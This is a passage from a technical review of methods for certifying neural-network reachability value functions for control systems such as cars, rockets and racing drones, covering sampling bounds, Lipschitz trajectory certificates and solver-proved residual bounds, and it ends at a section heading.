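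A union bound also works when the designer lists the candidate levels in advance. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates et al., 2021) treats each candidate as a hypothesis and tests it at a significance level of β divided by the number of candidates. The designer may then choose any that pass. With 3,684,118 runs per candidate and a target of ε = 10⁻⁴ at β = 10⁻¹⁶, a single candidate may have up to 221 failures. With 1,000 candidates, each may have up to 208.

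No list is needed if one batch serves for all levels and the chosen level is the learned value of one of the N sampled states. Given that state, the others are still independent draws, so they can test the set above its value. Adding up the error probabilities for the N possible choices multiplies β by N, which turns 10⁻¹⁶ into about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the sample size above. Lin and Bansal's results at β = 10⁻¹⁶ would therefore keep a very high confidence even after a search over thresholds. The 90% statement about the set with 731 failures has no such margin, and it would be meaningless if that set had been picked from many candidates because of its count.

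A nested-set argument can avoid dividing β among the tests. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) considers a family of sets ordered by a threshold, with a risk that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. The designer starts at a strict threshold and relaxes it for as long as the upper bound on the risk stays below the target. The final set can be too risky only if the designer has passed the threshold at which the true risk equals the target. That threshold is unknown but fixed, and the test there gives a false pass with probability at most β, so the other tests don't add to the probability of error.

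Raising the level produces nested safe sets, each contained in the one before, but the unsafe share of the set may not fall. Suppose a set fills 0.8 of the state space and contains a failing volume of 0.00008, a share of 0.0001. A higher level might halve the set but leave a failing volume of 0.00006, which raises the share to 0.00015. This happens when the failures are outliers with high learned values, which is also when a designer would want to tolerate them. The failing volume as a fraction of the whole state space cannot increase as the level rises, so the designer can apply the nested-set argument to that volume and then divide by the volume of the set.

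Angelopoulos and colleagues offer another solution for risks that can both rise and fall. In fixed-sequence testing, the designer chooses an order of levels beforehand, tests each at the full β, and stops at the first failure. A mistake requires a false pass at the first bad level in the sequence, so again only one test matters. The order affects the size of the final set but not the validity of the guarantee. If an early candidate contains a cluster of outliers, the search stops there and never reaches better sets later in the order.

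For designers who do not want to commit to any rule, *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) gives upper bounds that hold simultaneously over a range of thresholds, provided that the loss only increases or only decreases as the threshold rises. A user can inspect the curve of bounds and pick any point on it.

The simplest remedy is a holdout sample. The designer chooses the threshold by any method, fixes it, draws fresh states from the resulting set and applies the binomial bound once. Dietrich and colleagues recommended this in 2025 for any estimated reachable set, including one from a neural network. Wait-and-judge, the slower scenario method in their quadrotor comparison, reuses the fitting data. It counts the samples whose removal would change the solution, so it must re-solve the optimisation problem with each sample left out in turn.

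Results for the chaotic oscillator were similar to those for the quadrotor. With an even split between fitting and testing, the holdout method gave ε = 0.018 in 10 to 15 seconds, compared with 0.035 in about 22 minutes for wait-and-judge. The holdout method gives a loose bound when the test sample is too small. With ten test outcomes, ε was 0.874, the lowest value ten outcomes can support at β = 10⁻⁹ even if none fails. Another experiment estimated a tube containing all trajectories of a simple linear system. Of 1,500 test trajectories, 138 (9.2%) left the tube, and the upper bound on the true share was 14.4%.

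Reusing the data makes more sense when each run is expensive, for example on a physical aircraft. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) shows how to certify a design with the same samples that produced it, even for a property that wasn't considered in the design procedure. The bound depends on the design's complexity, which is roughly the number of samples needed to reproduce the design plus the number that violate the extra property. With a complexity of 731, N = 3,684,118 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, ε would be 0.000271, slightly above the 0.000265 from the binomial formula.

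However, the procedure must satisfy three conditions: the order of the samples must not matter, adding a sample that the design already handles must leave the design unchanged, and adding one that it mishandles must change it. Someone who picks an attractive point from a plot is not following such a procedure. For a learned reachable tube with a fast simulator, a second batch of samples is usually the better choice because it requires no theory about how the threshold was chosen.

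### Retraining on rollout margins

None of these bounds changes the network's ranking of states. If many failing states rank high, any threshold that gives a large set also admits many failures. Lin and Bansal therefore change the ranking. The ideal score is the rollout margin J, because the set with J > 0 contains exactly the states from which the learned policy succeeds.

For binning, they had trained a separate network to predict J. Here they simulate a training set of states and retrain the value network itself to match the recorded margins. The loss is the squared error, but errors below the true margin are weighted only a thousandth as much as errors above it, so training concentrates on states that look safer than they are. For each version saved during training, they find its highest prediction for any failing state in a separate validation set, and they keep the version for which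 this is lowest. They use the retrained network only to decide which states count as safe, and the control policy still comes from the original network.

Lin and Bansal then searched for the largest set that met ε = 10⁻⁴ at β = 10⁻¹⁶, with and without retraining:

| Problem | State variables | Safe volume before | Safe volume after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Dubins cars | 9 | 0.782 | 0.80 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
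| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

For the three cars, the gain is 2.3% and is most visible when the third car is between the other two. Accepting failures has a far larger effect on this problem. The zero-failure method certified a volume of 0.56 at ε = 10⁻⁵, while accepting failures with the original ranking already gives 0.782 at ε = 10⁻⁴.

The rocket's safe volume grew by 9.58%, mainly in the lower left of the state space. Trajectories from there leave the region on which the network was trained, so its values are unreliable. The ordering of the values was still good enough to steer the rocket to the landing zone, so rollouts succeeded from states that the original values had left out of the safe volume.

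In the third problem the rocket must also avoid a zone 100 m high and 10 m wide to the left of the landing zone, and must not descend below the landing zone's altitude. No level of the original value function met the target. After retraining, with the policy unchanged, a set covering 19% of the state space met it. The original network could evidently steer well from many states that it could not distinguish from failing ones. The true safe set is unknown for this problem, so it is unclear how much of it the 19% represents.

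Retraining cannot recover a state from which the policy fails, even if a better policy would succeed there. The final test also needs states that were not used for training or to choose the saved version. With such states, poor predictions only reduce the volume of the resulting set, as with binning.

Givens and colleagues introduce caution earlier, by training the value function itself to be conservative. Their network subtracts a positive quantity from the margin function l, so the learned value cannot exceed the current margin. One loss term pushes the residual past zero to the safe side by a chosen amount, and another keeps the network from marking every state as unsafe. On four problems, including a nine-dimensional one with several vehicles and a quadrotor with 13 state variables, the method marked fewer unsafe states as safe than DeepReach did and led to fewer collisions. The proof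 that the method's safe set contains no unsafe states applies to an exact solution of the modified equation. A trained network only approximates that solution, so the finished set still has to pass a test.

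## Lipschitz bounds around simulated trajectories

No finite number of successful random runs can rule out a small share of unsafe states. Li and colleagues avoid this limit by using the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics to certify a whole neighbourhood from one simulated trajectory.

They study reach-avoid problems, in which the system has to enter a goal region without violating a constraint on the way. The goal margin r(x) is positive inside the goal, and the constraint margin c(x) is positive wherever the constraints hold. Time advances in steps, T is now a number of steps, and the dynamics give the next state directly:

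x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, d_t)

The disturbance d_t can take any value with norm at most w. The safe set contains the states from which some policy reaches the goal in finite time without a violation under every allowed disturbance. In a pure avoidance problem, such as the Dubins car and the disc, r drops out and c must stay positive for all T steps.

### How far a nearby trajectory can drift

The program first simulates a nominal trajectory x̄_0, x̄_1, …, x̄_T without disturbances. At each step the learned policy π picks the control ū_t = π(x̄_t), and the program records it. Now take any other starting state x_0 within a distance ρ of x̄_0, apply the same recorded controls, and let the disturbance act:

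x_{t+1} = f(x_t, ū_t, d_t)

Two Lipschitz constants limit the gap between the two trajectories. L_x bounds how much the next state changes per unit change in the present state, and L_d does the same for the disturbance. Inserting the intermediate point f(x_t, ū_t, 0) splits the gap after one step into two parts:

‖x_{t+1} − x̄_{t+1}‖ ≤ ‖f(x_t, ū_t, d_t) − f(x_t, ū_t, 0)‖ + ‖f(x_t, ū_t, 0) − f(x̄_t, ū_t, 0)‖ ≤ L_d w + L_x ‖x_t − x̄_t‖

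So each step multiplies the old gap by at most L_x and adds at most L_d w. After t steps, the gap is at most

Δ_t = L_x^t ρ + Σ_{τ=0}^{t−1} L_x^τ L_d w

The proof is by induction. At t = 0 the sum is empty, so Δ_0 = ρ, the largest initial gap. If the gap at step t is at most Δ_t, the gap at step t + 1 is at most L_x Δ_t + L_d w. Multiplying Δ_t by L_x raises every power of L_x by one, and adding L_d w restores the zeroth-power term of the sum, so the result is Δ_{t+1}.

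The first term of Δ_t comes from the initial offset and the sum comes from the disturbances. If L_x is above 1, both grow exponentially. If it is below 1, the effect of the initial offset shrinks to zero and Δ_t approaches L_d w/(1 − L_x).

### From the drift bound to a certified ball

The margins also have Lipschitz constants, L_r and L_c. A state within Δ_t of x̄_t therefore has a goal margin of at least r(x̄_t) − L_r Δ_t and a constraint margin of at least c(x̄_t) − L_c Δ_t. The program looks for a step t ≤ T such that

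r(x̄_t) − L_r Δ_t > 0, and c(x̄_τ) − L_c Δ_τ > 0 for every τ from 0 to t

If it finds one, the whole ball of radius ρ around x̄_0 is safe. Under the recorded controls, a trajectory from any state in the ball, with any sequence of allowed disturbances, stays within Δ_τ of the nominal one at every step. Its constraint margin is therefore positive up to step t and its goal margin is positive at step t, so it reaches the goal without a violation. Checking the whole ball this way takes one simulation and a few subtractions.

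Li and colleagues write the same test as a lower bound on the value function:

V̌(x̄_0) = max over t ≤ T of min{ γ^t (r(x̄_t) − L_r Δ_t), min over τ ≤ t of γ^τ (c(x̄_τ) − L_c Δ_τ) }

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. It changes the size of V̌ but not its sign, so V̌ > 0 is equivalent to the condition above.

A negative result is inconclusive, since the nominal run may have been poor or the drift bound too loose. A short horizon can also cause a rejection if the system would reach the goal only after the horizon ends. The test also requires all trajectories from the ball to be inside the goal at a single step t, while the definition of the safe set lets the arrival time depend on the disturbance.

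The Dubins car shows how the test would apply to a DeepReach network. Suppose the car heads for the centre of the disc from 0.65 m away and the learned policy correctly steers at full lock. The car then clears the disc by 5.3 cm after about 0.8 seconds. In continuous time, an initial offset can grow by a factor of at most e^{Lt}, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the right-hand side of ẋ = f(x, u). For this car L = 0.6, because its motion depends only on its heading and its speed is 0.6 m/s, so the factor is at most about 1.6 after 0.8 seconds. The run therefore certifies a ball of radius 0.033 around the starting state, or 3.3 cm if only the position is off and 1.9 degrees if only the heading is.

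### Recorded controls instead of feedback

The test uses only the constants of the dynamics and the margins, which an engineer can often derive from the equations of motion. The neural network only supplies a list of controls, so the test does not depend on the network's Lipschitz constant, size, architecture or training method.

This independence comes from replaying the recorded controls. If the policy reacted to each trajectory separately, two nearby states would receive different controls, and the gap between them could grow by a factor of up to L_x + L_u L_π per step, where L_u is the sensitivity of the next state to the control and L_π is the Lipschitz constant of the policy. For example, if a drone's policy changes its acceleration from −1 to +1 m/s² as the drone moves 20 cm sideways, L_π is at least 10. With L_x ≈ 1.05 and L_u ≈ 0.1, the gap could then double at every step and reach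 nearly 50,000 times its initial size after 15 steps. A DeepReach policy that switches abruptly between full left and full right steering has no finite L_π.

Replaying the controls avoids this blow-up but leaves out the corrections a real policy would make. A drone that starts with an unplanned sideways speed of 0.1 m/s drifts 15 cm off course in 1.5 seconds under the recorded controls. The learned policy would probably correct this drift. The test therefore rejects many balls from which the policy would succeed.

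The proof also covers only the recorded control sequence, which Li and colleagues call the "certified control inputs". The ball lies inside the true safe set, since a successful control sequence exists for every state in it. But if the machine starts near the edge of the ball and follows the feedback policy, it applies different controls, and the proof no longer covers the run. An engineer who needs the guarantee in flight has to play back the recorded sequence, at least as a fallback. The ball does allow for errors in measuring the starting state, because if sensors locate the machine to within ρ, its actual state is in the ball and the recorded controls work from there too.

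Other verification tools account for feedback by passing whole sets of states through both the dynamics and the network. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou say that existing tools of this kind are often too conservative or too slow for online planning, and propose a version that runs many such calculations in parallel.

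Replay also works with a learned Hamilton-Jacobi value function. In *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026) train a network that takes an obstacle map and returns a value function for a wheeled robot with three state variables. They simulate the induced policy without disturbances, record its controls, and tighten the goal and obstacle margins by a known bound on how far disturbances can push the robot off course. The bound covers only the robot's position, because the margins do not depend on its heading. It starts at zero because it assumes one exact starting state rather than a ball of states. They use random sampling to cover other starting states.

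### A drone in front of a gate

Li and colleagues' main example, a drone race, shows how quickly Δ_t grows. Two small drones fly towards a gate. The controlled drone starts behind and has to overtake the other, which steers itself towards the gate but can deviate from its planned acceleration by up to 0.1 m/s². The state has 12 variables, with three position and three velocity coordinates for each drone. To reach the goal, the controlled drone must be ahead of its opponent, faster than it, and within 0.3 m of the gate's axis both horizontally and vertically.

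Along each axis, a drone is a double integrator, a system whose control is its acceleration a. With steps of 0.1 seconds, which Smith and colleagues use for the same race, the equations are

p_{t+1} = p_t + 0.1 v_t + 0.005 a_t,  v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.1 a_t

At every step, a velocity offset adds a tenth of its value to the position. The largest factor by which an offset in the state can grow in one step is L_x = 0.05 + √(1 + 0.05²) ≈ 1.051. A unit of acceleration changes the next state by √(0.005² + 0.1²), so L_d ≈ 0.1. The calculation below uses ρ = 0.1 and w = 0.1. It treats both drones as double integrators and leaves out the opponent's own controller, which would change L_x somewhat.

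| Steps | Growth factor L_x^t | True growth over t steps | Drift from the initial offset | Drift from disturbances | Δ_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.65 | 1.62 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 15 | 2.12 | 2.00 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| 30 | 4.48 | 3.30 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 1.13 |

A drone exactly on the gate's axis has a margin of 0.3 m on either side. After 10 steps the bound is 0.29 m, which leaves 1 cm of that margin. After 11 steps it is 0.32 m, and no ball of this radius can pass the test, however well the policy flies the drone. Li and colleagues run the certificate over 15 steps, but with these numbers no ball could pass the test in the last five.

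Part of the excess comes from multiplying single-step bounds. L_x is the growth factor for the worst initial offset over one step, which is a particular mix of position and velocity. That step changes the mix, so the offset is no longer the worst one for the next step, but L_x^t applies the worst-case factor at every step. Over 30 steps, a velocity offset adds three times itself to the position, so the true growth factor is 1.5 + √(1 + 1.5²) ≈ 3.3, while the bound is about 4.5.

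At 15 steps this effect is small, and most of the loss comes from using one number for the drift of all 12 coordinates. The gate condition depends only on the controlled drone's sideways position. The disturbance accounts for half of Δ_15, but in this race it acts only on the opponent, so it cannot push the controlled drone away from the gate's axis. An initial offset of 0.1 can shift the controlled drone's sideways position by at most 0.1 × √(1 + 1.5²), or 0.18 m, in 15 steps, and the shift would stay below 0.3 m until step 28. Tracking the sideways position separately would nearly triple the time over which the test can succeed for the gate condition.

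The choice of L_r can limit the test even more. If r is the smallest of the six expressions that define the goal, L_r has to be large enough for all of them. The lead over the opponent is the difference between two positions, and it changes by up to √2 per unit change in the state because the two drones can move in opposite directions. With L_r = √2, the test can succeed only up to step 6.

### Tighter bounds on the drift

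Researchers had widened simulations into tubes long before anyone applied the idea to learned policies. Fan and Mitra (2015), in *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation*, verify systems without a control input. Their program covers the set of starting states with balls, simulates from each centre, and widens the trajectory by a bound on how far other trajectories from the same ball can drift from it. If the widened tube avoids the unsafe region, the ball passes. If the simulated trajectory is certain to enter the unsafe region, the program reports that the system is unsafe. Otherwise it replaces the ball with smaller ones and tries again. This procedure is guaranteed to end with the right answer if the system is safe by some margin or if a starting state is unsafe. Li and colleagues have no such guarantee, because a poorly performing policy can leave a safe state uncertified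 at every radius.

Fan and Mitra found the Lipschitz bound too loose to use over a whole run, since it grows exponentially even for some systems whose trajectories converge. They use it only to find a rough region that must contain all the nearby trajectories over one short interval. Within that region they bound the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f. This eigenvalue is the fastest rate at which two nearby trajectories can separate, so the tube narrows if the eigenvalue is negative.

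For the Dubins car, the eigenvalue is 0.3 everywhere, half the Lipschitz constant. With the rate e^{0.3t}, the run from 0.65 m certifies a ball of radius about 4.2 cm instead of 3.3 cm. The geometry of the turn would allow about 4.8 cm.

A change of coordinates can tighten the bound much more over long horizons. For the double integrator, L_x^100 is about 148, while the true growth factor over 100 steps is about 10. Weighting velocity five times as much as position in the norm greatly reduces the relative growth per step, and the bound after 100 steps falls to 13.6, including the larger initial ball that this norm requires. The best weight increases in proportion to the horizon, and choosing it for each horizon makes the bound grow linearly with time instead of exponentially.

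Fan and Mitra also account for numerical errors in the simulation and for motion between recorded times. The discrete-time certificate covers only the recorded times. A drone flying at 0.7 m/s moves 7 cm in a tenth of a second, so an engineer has to make sure separately that it can't touch anything between those times.

Li and colleagues offer a tighter certificate of their own, based on second-order cone programs. These are optimisation problems with a linear objective and constraints that limit the length of a vector, and standard software solves them quickly and to a guaranteed optimum. The program again starts from the recorded controls, but it describes the reachable states at step t by a set of inequalities instead of a ball:

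- The starting state lies within ρ of x̄_0, and each disturbance has a norm of at most w.
- Each next state lies between a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on f, coordinate by coordinate.

It then minimises each goal condition and each constraint over this set. If every minimum is positive at the required steps, the ball passes. For a double integrator with recorded controls, the dynamics are linear, so the lower and upper bounds coincide and the set contains exactly the states the drones can reach. The calculation then tracks which disturbance affects which coordinate, so the opponent's acceleration no longer reduces the controlled drone's margin at the gate.

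The method requires a goal with flat sides and constraints of the form ½xᵀQx + qᵀx + b > 0, where Q has no negative eigenvalues. A minimum distance between two drones is a constraint of this form. The set of allowed states is then non-convex, because it surrounds a forbidden zone, and would be hard to optimise over. The certificate instead minimises the squared distance over the reachable states. Both that function and that set are convex, so any minimum the solver finds is global.

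The drone race has six goal conditions and five constraints. One constraint keeps the controlled drone out of the airflow beneath its opponent. At equal heights, the two must stay more than √0.2 m (about 45 cm) apart horizontally, and this minimum distance increases as the controlled drone flies lower. Because the distance changes with height, the constraint does not quite fit the required form. The program therefore finds the greatest height by which the opponent could be above the controlled drone and uses the corresponding distance for all reachable states. The result remains valid but is somewhat more conservative.

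Li and colleagues state that, for the cone certificate to be the better of the two, the flat-sided goal and the quadratic constraints must describe the real ones exactly, and the set of reachable states must lie within the ball of radius Δ_t. If the real goal is curved, replacing it with a smaller, flat-sided one can lose more than the tighter drift bound gains. They also allow a simpler version that uses that ball as the set of reachable states. It avoids the loss from L_r and L_c, but its drift bound is as loose as before. At the gate, it could succeed up to step 10 instead of step 6. For the full version, the gate condition alone would allow 28 steps.

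### The discounted value function

The title of Li and colleagues' paper refers to a different Lipschitz constant, that of the value function. They learn

V_γ(x) = max over policies, min over disturbances, of the best min{ γ^t r(x_t), min over τ ≤ t of γ^τ c(x_τ) } over all times t

The discount factor multiplies both margins, so a late arrival counts less than an early one. It never changes their signs, so V_γ is positive exactly on the safe set for every γ between 0 and 1. The function comes from an earlier version of the work, *Infinite Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

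V_γ is Lipschitz continuous if γL_f < 1, where L_f (L_x above) is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics in the state. If two trajectories start a distance s apart and have the same controls and disturbances, they are at most L_f^t s apart after t steps. Their margins then differ by at most L L_f^t s, where L is the larger of L_r and L_c. Discounting reduces this bound to L(γL_f)^t s, which is at most Ls at every step if γL_f < 1, so V_γ has the Lipschitz constant L. For a double integrator with steps of 0.1 seconds, this condition requires γ to be below 0.951. Li and colleagues use 0.95.

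Without discounting, the value function can be discontinuous. An example is the system x_{t+1} = 1.01x_t + 0.01(u_t + d_t), with control u_t in [−1, 1] and disturbance d_t in [−0.5, 0.5]. The goal is x < −1 and the constraint is x > −2. From any state just below 0.5, the control can slowly bring the system to the goal despite the worst disturbance. From 0.5 itself, the worst disturbance holds the system in place forever. The undiscounted value stays well above zero right up to 0.5 and then drops abruptly, because even a very late arrival is not discounted. The discounted value falls smoothly to zero as the arrival time grows.

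A continuous function is easier for a network to fit. Li and colleagues train their network with reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error. One network controls the system while another learns to disturb it. The training error fell faster with a discount factor of γ = 0.95 than with γ = 0.9999. But if γ is too small, a state that reaches the goal late has a value close to zero, and small errors in the network can turn it negative, which makes the learned safe set smaller than it should be.

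The certificate would be equally valid for a policy from an undiscounted or discontinuous value function, because the proof uses only the recorded controls and the constants L_x, L_d, L_r and L_c. Discounting may still help more balls pass the test. Li and colleagues prove that, for small enough γ, a policy that reaches the goal slowly ranks below a faster one. A policy that arrives early loses less of its margin to Δ_t, which grows with time. A policy trained only for the largest margin, regardless of when it occurs, may arrive later and fail the test from the same states.

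### The drone and highway tests

Li and colleagues tested both certificates on the drone race and on a simulated highway problem with ten state variables. In the highway problem, the controlled car has to overtake one vehicle and avoid an oncoming one, while both of those vehicles vary their acceleration unpredictably. The certification horizon was 15 steps for the drones and 30 for the highway.

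The timing tests checked a ball of radius 0.1 around each of 10,000 random states in each problem. Both certificates ran at 10 Hz in these examples, fast enough to check the drone's surroundings once per 0.1-second step. The Lipschitz certificate is faster because it needs only one simulation and a few subtractions. The time per ball grows polynomially with the number of state variables and with the horizon. However, covering a whole region in advance requires many balls, and their number grows much faster with dimension.

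They then simulated the learned policy, with random disturbances, from starting states drawn uniformly from three sets. The success rates were as follows:

| Starting states | Drone race | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| A large bounded region | 76.6% | 87.8% |
| The learned safe set | 88.9% | 99.2% |
| The set certified by cone programs | 100% | 100% |

In the drone race, the policy failed from about one in nine of the states the network marked safe, although a better policy may succeed from some of the states where this one failed.

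The 100% rates are consistent with the theory but do not test it severely, because the simulations used random disturbances, which largely cancel out over time. A constant push of 0.1 m/s² moves the opponent about 11 cm in 1.5 seconds, while independent random pushes within the same limit typically move it about 2 cm. However, these runs used the feedback policy, which the proof does not cover, so they provide separate evidence that the policy works at least as well as the recorded controls under mild disturbances.

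Li and colleagues compared their policy with three established methods for constrained reinforcement learning, whose policies failed from some certified states. In the drone race, one method did not converge, and the other two succeeded from 96.7% and 99.5% of the certified states. On the highway, the three methods succeeded from 91.1%, 88.5% and 94.5%. These failures are consistent with the certificate, which shows only that a particular sequence of controls works from each ball. On the highway, all three methods did slightly worse in the certified set than in the larger learned set, so the certified states were not simply the easy ones.

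For the hardware test, Li and colleagues drew 50 starting states from the set certified by cone programs and flew two Crazyflie drones, which are small quadrotors. In one start, the controlled drone was 2.3 m in front of the gate and 0.9 m to the side of its axis, flying forward at 0.7 m/s. Its opponent was 51 cm away, slightly more than the 45 cm that the airflow rule requires.

This start shows why the cone certificate matters. The drone can accelerate at no more than 1 m/s² along each axis, so it needs 11 steps of 0.1 seconds to come within 0.3 m of the axis. By then Δ_t in the example above is 0.32, and the simple Lipschitz certificate with ρ = 0.1 would reject the ball. After 13 steps, the drone can be about 5 cm from the axis. An initial offset of 0.1 can shift it sideways by at most 16 cm, which leaves 9 cm to spare at the gate.

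The controlled drone overtook its opponent from all 50 starting states, but Li and colleagues excluded a few crashes as outliers, which they attribute to weak batteries and to natural light that disrupted the cameras tracking the drones. The exclusions are reasonable for a test of the mathematics, because the proof assumes that the drone accelerates as commanded and that its starting position is known to within ρ. An operator would have to count those crashes, and a certificate based on the equations of motion cannot predict how often they occur. Even without them, 50 successes in 50 independent runs would, on their own, be consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8% at 95% confidence. The case for a lower rate depends on the proof and on how well its constants describe the real drones.

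*Certified Learning of Safety Certificates* (Choi, Chuang and colleagues, slides, February 2025) lists two limitations of this approach: it is "conservative by design", and a policy learned offline may later face conditions that differ from those in training. If only the obstacles or the goal change, the number of balls that pass may change, but certified balls remain safe because each check runs a new simulation of the current situation. If the machine itself changes, for example because it carries a heavier load, the model f and its constants may be wrong, and the certificate can then fail. To address the conservatism, Smith and colleagues estimate the drift from sampled pairs of trajectories, which gives up the deterministic guarantee.

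## Worst-case error bounds on the learned value function

A trajectory certificate covers one ball of starting states at a time. To guarantee a whole region, a designer can instead prove a bound on the network's error. If |Ṽ − V| ≤ e at every state in the region, then every state with Ṽ > e has V > 0 and is safe, and every state with Ṽ ≤ −e has V ≤ 0 and belongs to the BRT. States with −e < Ṽ ≤ e remain undecided.

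The threshold e serves the same purpose as the correction level δ, but it has to cover the largest error anywhere in the region, even deep inside the safe set, where a mistake of 20 cm changes no label. Because δ depends only on failing states, it can be much smaller than e. With e = 0.1 on the Dubins car, the designer could accept a car heading straight for the disc only from 0.71 m or more, compared with 0.58 m for a perfect value function. In return for this larger margin, the guarantee has no violation fraction and can't fail because of an unlucky sample.

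Since V is unknown, the proofs start from the residual.

### From checked points to every point

A program can evaluate the residual at only finitely many points. Let a be its largest absolute value on a grid, and suppose that every point in the region lies within a distance h of some grid point. If the residual has Lipschitz constant L, it changes by at most Lh between any point and the nearest grid point. Its absolute value is therefore at most a + Lh throughout the region.

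The difficulty is that a large L requires a fine grid. The Dubins network has four inputs, three for the state and one for time. In four dimensions, every point lies within h of some point on a grid with spacing h. With L = 10, reducing Lh to 0.03 requires a spacing of 0.003. A grid with that spacing has about 310 billion points if it covers a 2 m by 2 m area, all headings and one second.

L tends to be large because the residual already contains the first derivatives of Ṽ, so the second derivatives determine how fast it changes. For the expression D_t Ṽ + H,

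L ≤ K √(1 + F²) + G L_f

where K bounds the matrix of second derivatives of Ṽ, F bounds the speed ‖f‖ at which the state changes, G bounds the gradient of Ṽ with respect to the state, and L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. For the Dubins car, √(1 + F²) is about 1.6 and L_f is 0.6.

The simplest way to bound a network's derivatives is to multiply the norms of its layers. The norm of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. The product is a valid bound but a loose one, because the derivatives can reach it only if every neuron is at its steepest point and the most stretched direction in each layer lines up with that of the next. In a sine network, many neurons are near a peak or a trough, where they are almost flat. With the usual random starting weights, a wide hidden layer passes on a small change at roughly its original size, while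 its norm allows growth by a factor of 2.8. Over three such layers, the product overestimates the growth by a factor of about 23.

The excess is worse for second derivatives, where it can reach about 500, because they contain squares of the same factors. A sine neuron's slope is also zero where its curvature is greatest, and vice versa, but the product assumes the maximum of both. Many sine networks multiply their inputs by 30 in the first layer, which can multiply the second derivatives by 900.

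Estimating L from samples gives a smaller value but does not prove the error bound, because the proof needs an upper bound on L and the steepest slope in a sample cannot exceed the true L. The estimate also misses the steep sides of any narrow spike in the residual that falls between sampled points.

Sampled residuals can support an error bound if a separate constraint keeps the network smooth. *Convergence of kernel and neural-network methods for Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations on unbounded domains* (Nakano, 2026) derives error bounds from sampled squared residuals by constraining a norm that measures the size of the derivatives. For the kernel method, the bound depends on the fill distance, the h of the grid argument. For neural networks, it depends on the network and sample sizes and holds only with high probability.

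### From the residual to the value

A small residual everywhere is useful only if it implies a small value error. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, prove such a result for reachable tubes. They write the residual as D_t Ṽ + min{0, H}, an equivalent form of the equation for the tube. Suppose that Ṽ differs from the margin l by at most e₁ at the final time T, and that the residual lies between −e₂ and e₂ everywhere. Then

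|Ṽ(x, t) − V(x, t)| ≤ e₁ + e₂(T − t)

Their proof bounds V between two auxiliary value functions, one that adds e₂ for every second of the trajectory and one that subtracts it. If the network is differentiable, the bound that matters for safety follows from a shorter calculation. Let x_s be the state at a later time s on the trajectory that starts at x at time t and follows the induced policy.

1. Along the trajectory, Ṽ changes at the rate D_t Ṽ + H, which is at least −e₂. So Ṽ(x_s, s) ≥ Ṽ(x, t) − e₂(s − t).
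2. Now hold the state at x_s and advance only the time to T. Since min{0, H} is never positive, D_t Ṽ is also at least −e₂, and Ṽ(x_s, T) ≥ Ṽ(x_s, s) − e₂(T − s).
3. At the final time, l(x_s) ≥ Ṽ(x_s, T) − e₁.

Together these give l(x_s) ≥ Ṽ(x, t) − e₁ − e₂(T − t) for every s. If Ṽ(x, t) > e₁ + e₂(T − t), the margin l(x_s) therefore stays positive along the whole trajectory.

The calculation also shows that the learned policy succeeds from these states. A small value error alone would not imply this, because a function can be close to V and still have the wrong slopes. Since the policy succeeds there, neither the exact δ nor any sampled δ can exceed e. The proved bound may therefore discard more safe states than necessary, while the sampled bound may keep some unsafe ones.

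The trajectory has to stay where the residual bound holds. A Dubins car travels 0.6 m in one second, so if the bound covers a 2 m by 2 m area, only cars that start at least 0.6 m from its edge are certain to stay inside. These starting positions make up the central 16% of the area. A designer therefore has to verify a larger region than the one that needs the guarantee.

### How the solver proves the residual bound

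CARe proves the two limits with dReal, a solver for formulas with real-valued variables. The program writes the network and its derivatives as one symbolic expression, and dReal searches for a state and time at which the final-time error exceeds e₁ or the residual exceeds e₂. dReal splits the domain into boxes and discards each box in which its bounds on the expression rule out a violation. It computes these bounds separately for each box, so it doesn't need a single L for the whole region.

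If dReal discards every box, no violation exists. A reported violation may be spurious, because the solver allows a small tolerance. The program splits the question into several queries that run in parallel, and stops them all as soon as one finds a counterexample. Training then resumes with 10% of the samples drawn near the counterexample. The training loss includes both the mean error and the largest error in each batch, because the region with the largest error determines the bound.

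Solanki and colleagues tested the loop on a double integrator with two state variables and a one-second horizon, using a network with a single hidden layer of 16 sine neurons. They assigned 5% of the total bound to e₁ and 95% to e₂, and tried to reduce the total by 10% after each success.

| Bound e | Training before the check | Solver time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 837 s | 1,367 s | Proved |
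| 0.27 | none | 22 s | Counterexample |
| 0.27 | 181 s | 2,735 s | Proved |
| 0.243 | none | 5,537 s | Proved |
| 0.2187 | none | 237 s | Counterexample |

After the last counterexample, further training could not bring even the sampled loss below 0.2187, so 0.243 was the best certified bound. The solver took four times as long to prove 0.243 as 0.30, and the five checks took 2 hours and 45 minutes in total.

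The problem was to find the states that the system can reach from an initial disc, with the margin x₁² + x₂² − 0.5. This margin is −0.5 at the centre, so the certified error of 0.243 is about half the margin's magnitude there. Raising the threshold on the margin by this error would widen the disc from a radius of 0.71 to 0.86. The caption of the paper's plot, however, gives the radius as 0.25. If the caption is right, the error is about four times the margin's magnitude at the centre, and the bound is too loose to be of much use.

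Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that dReal limits the size of the network because every extra neuron lengthens the formula. They also allow a designer to use a sampled bound on the residual in the theorem, but they say the result is then not a formal certificate.

### Why the worst residual can stay large

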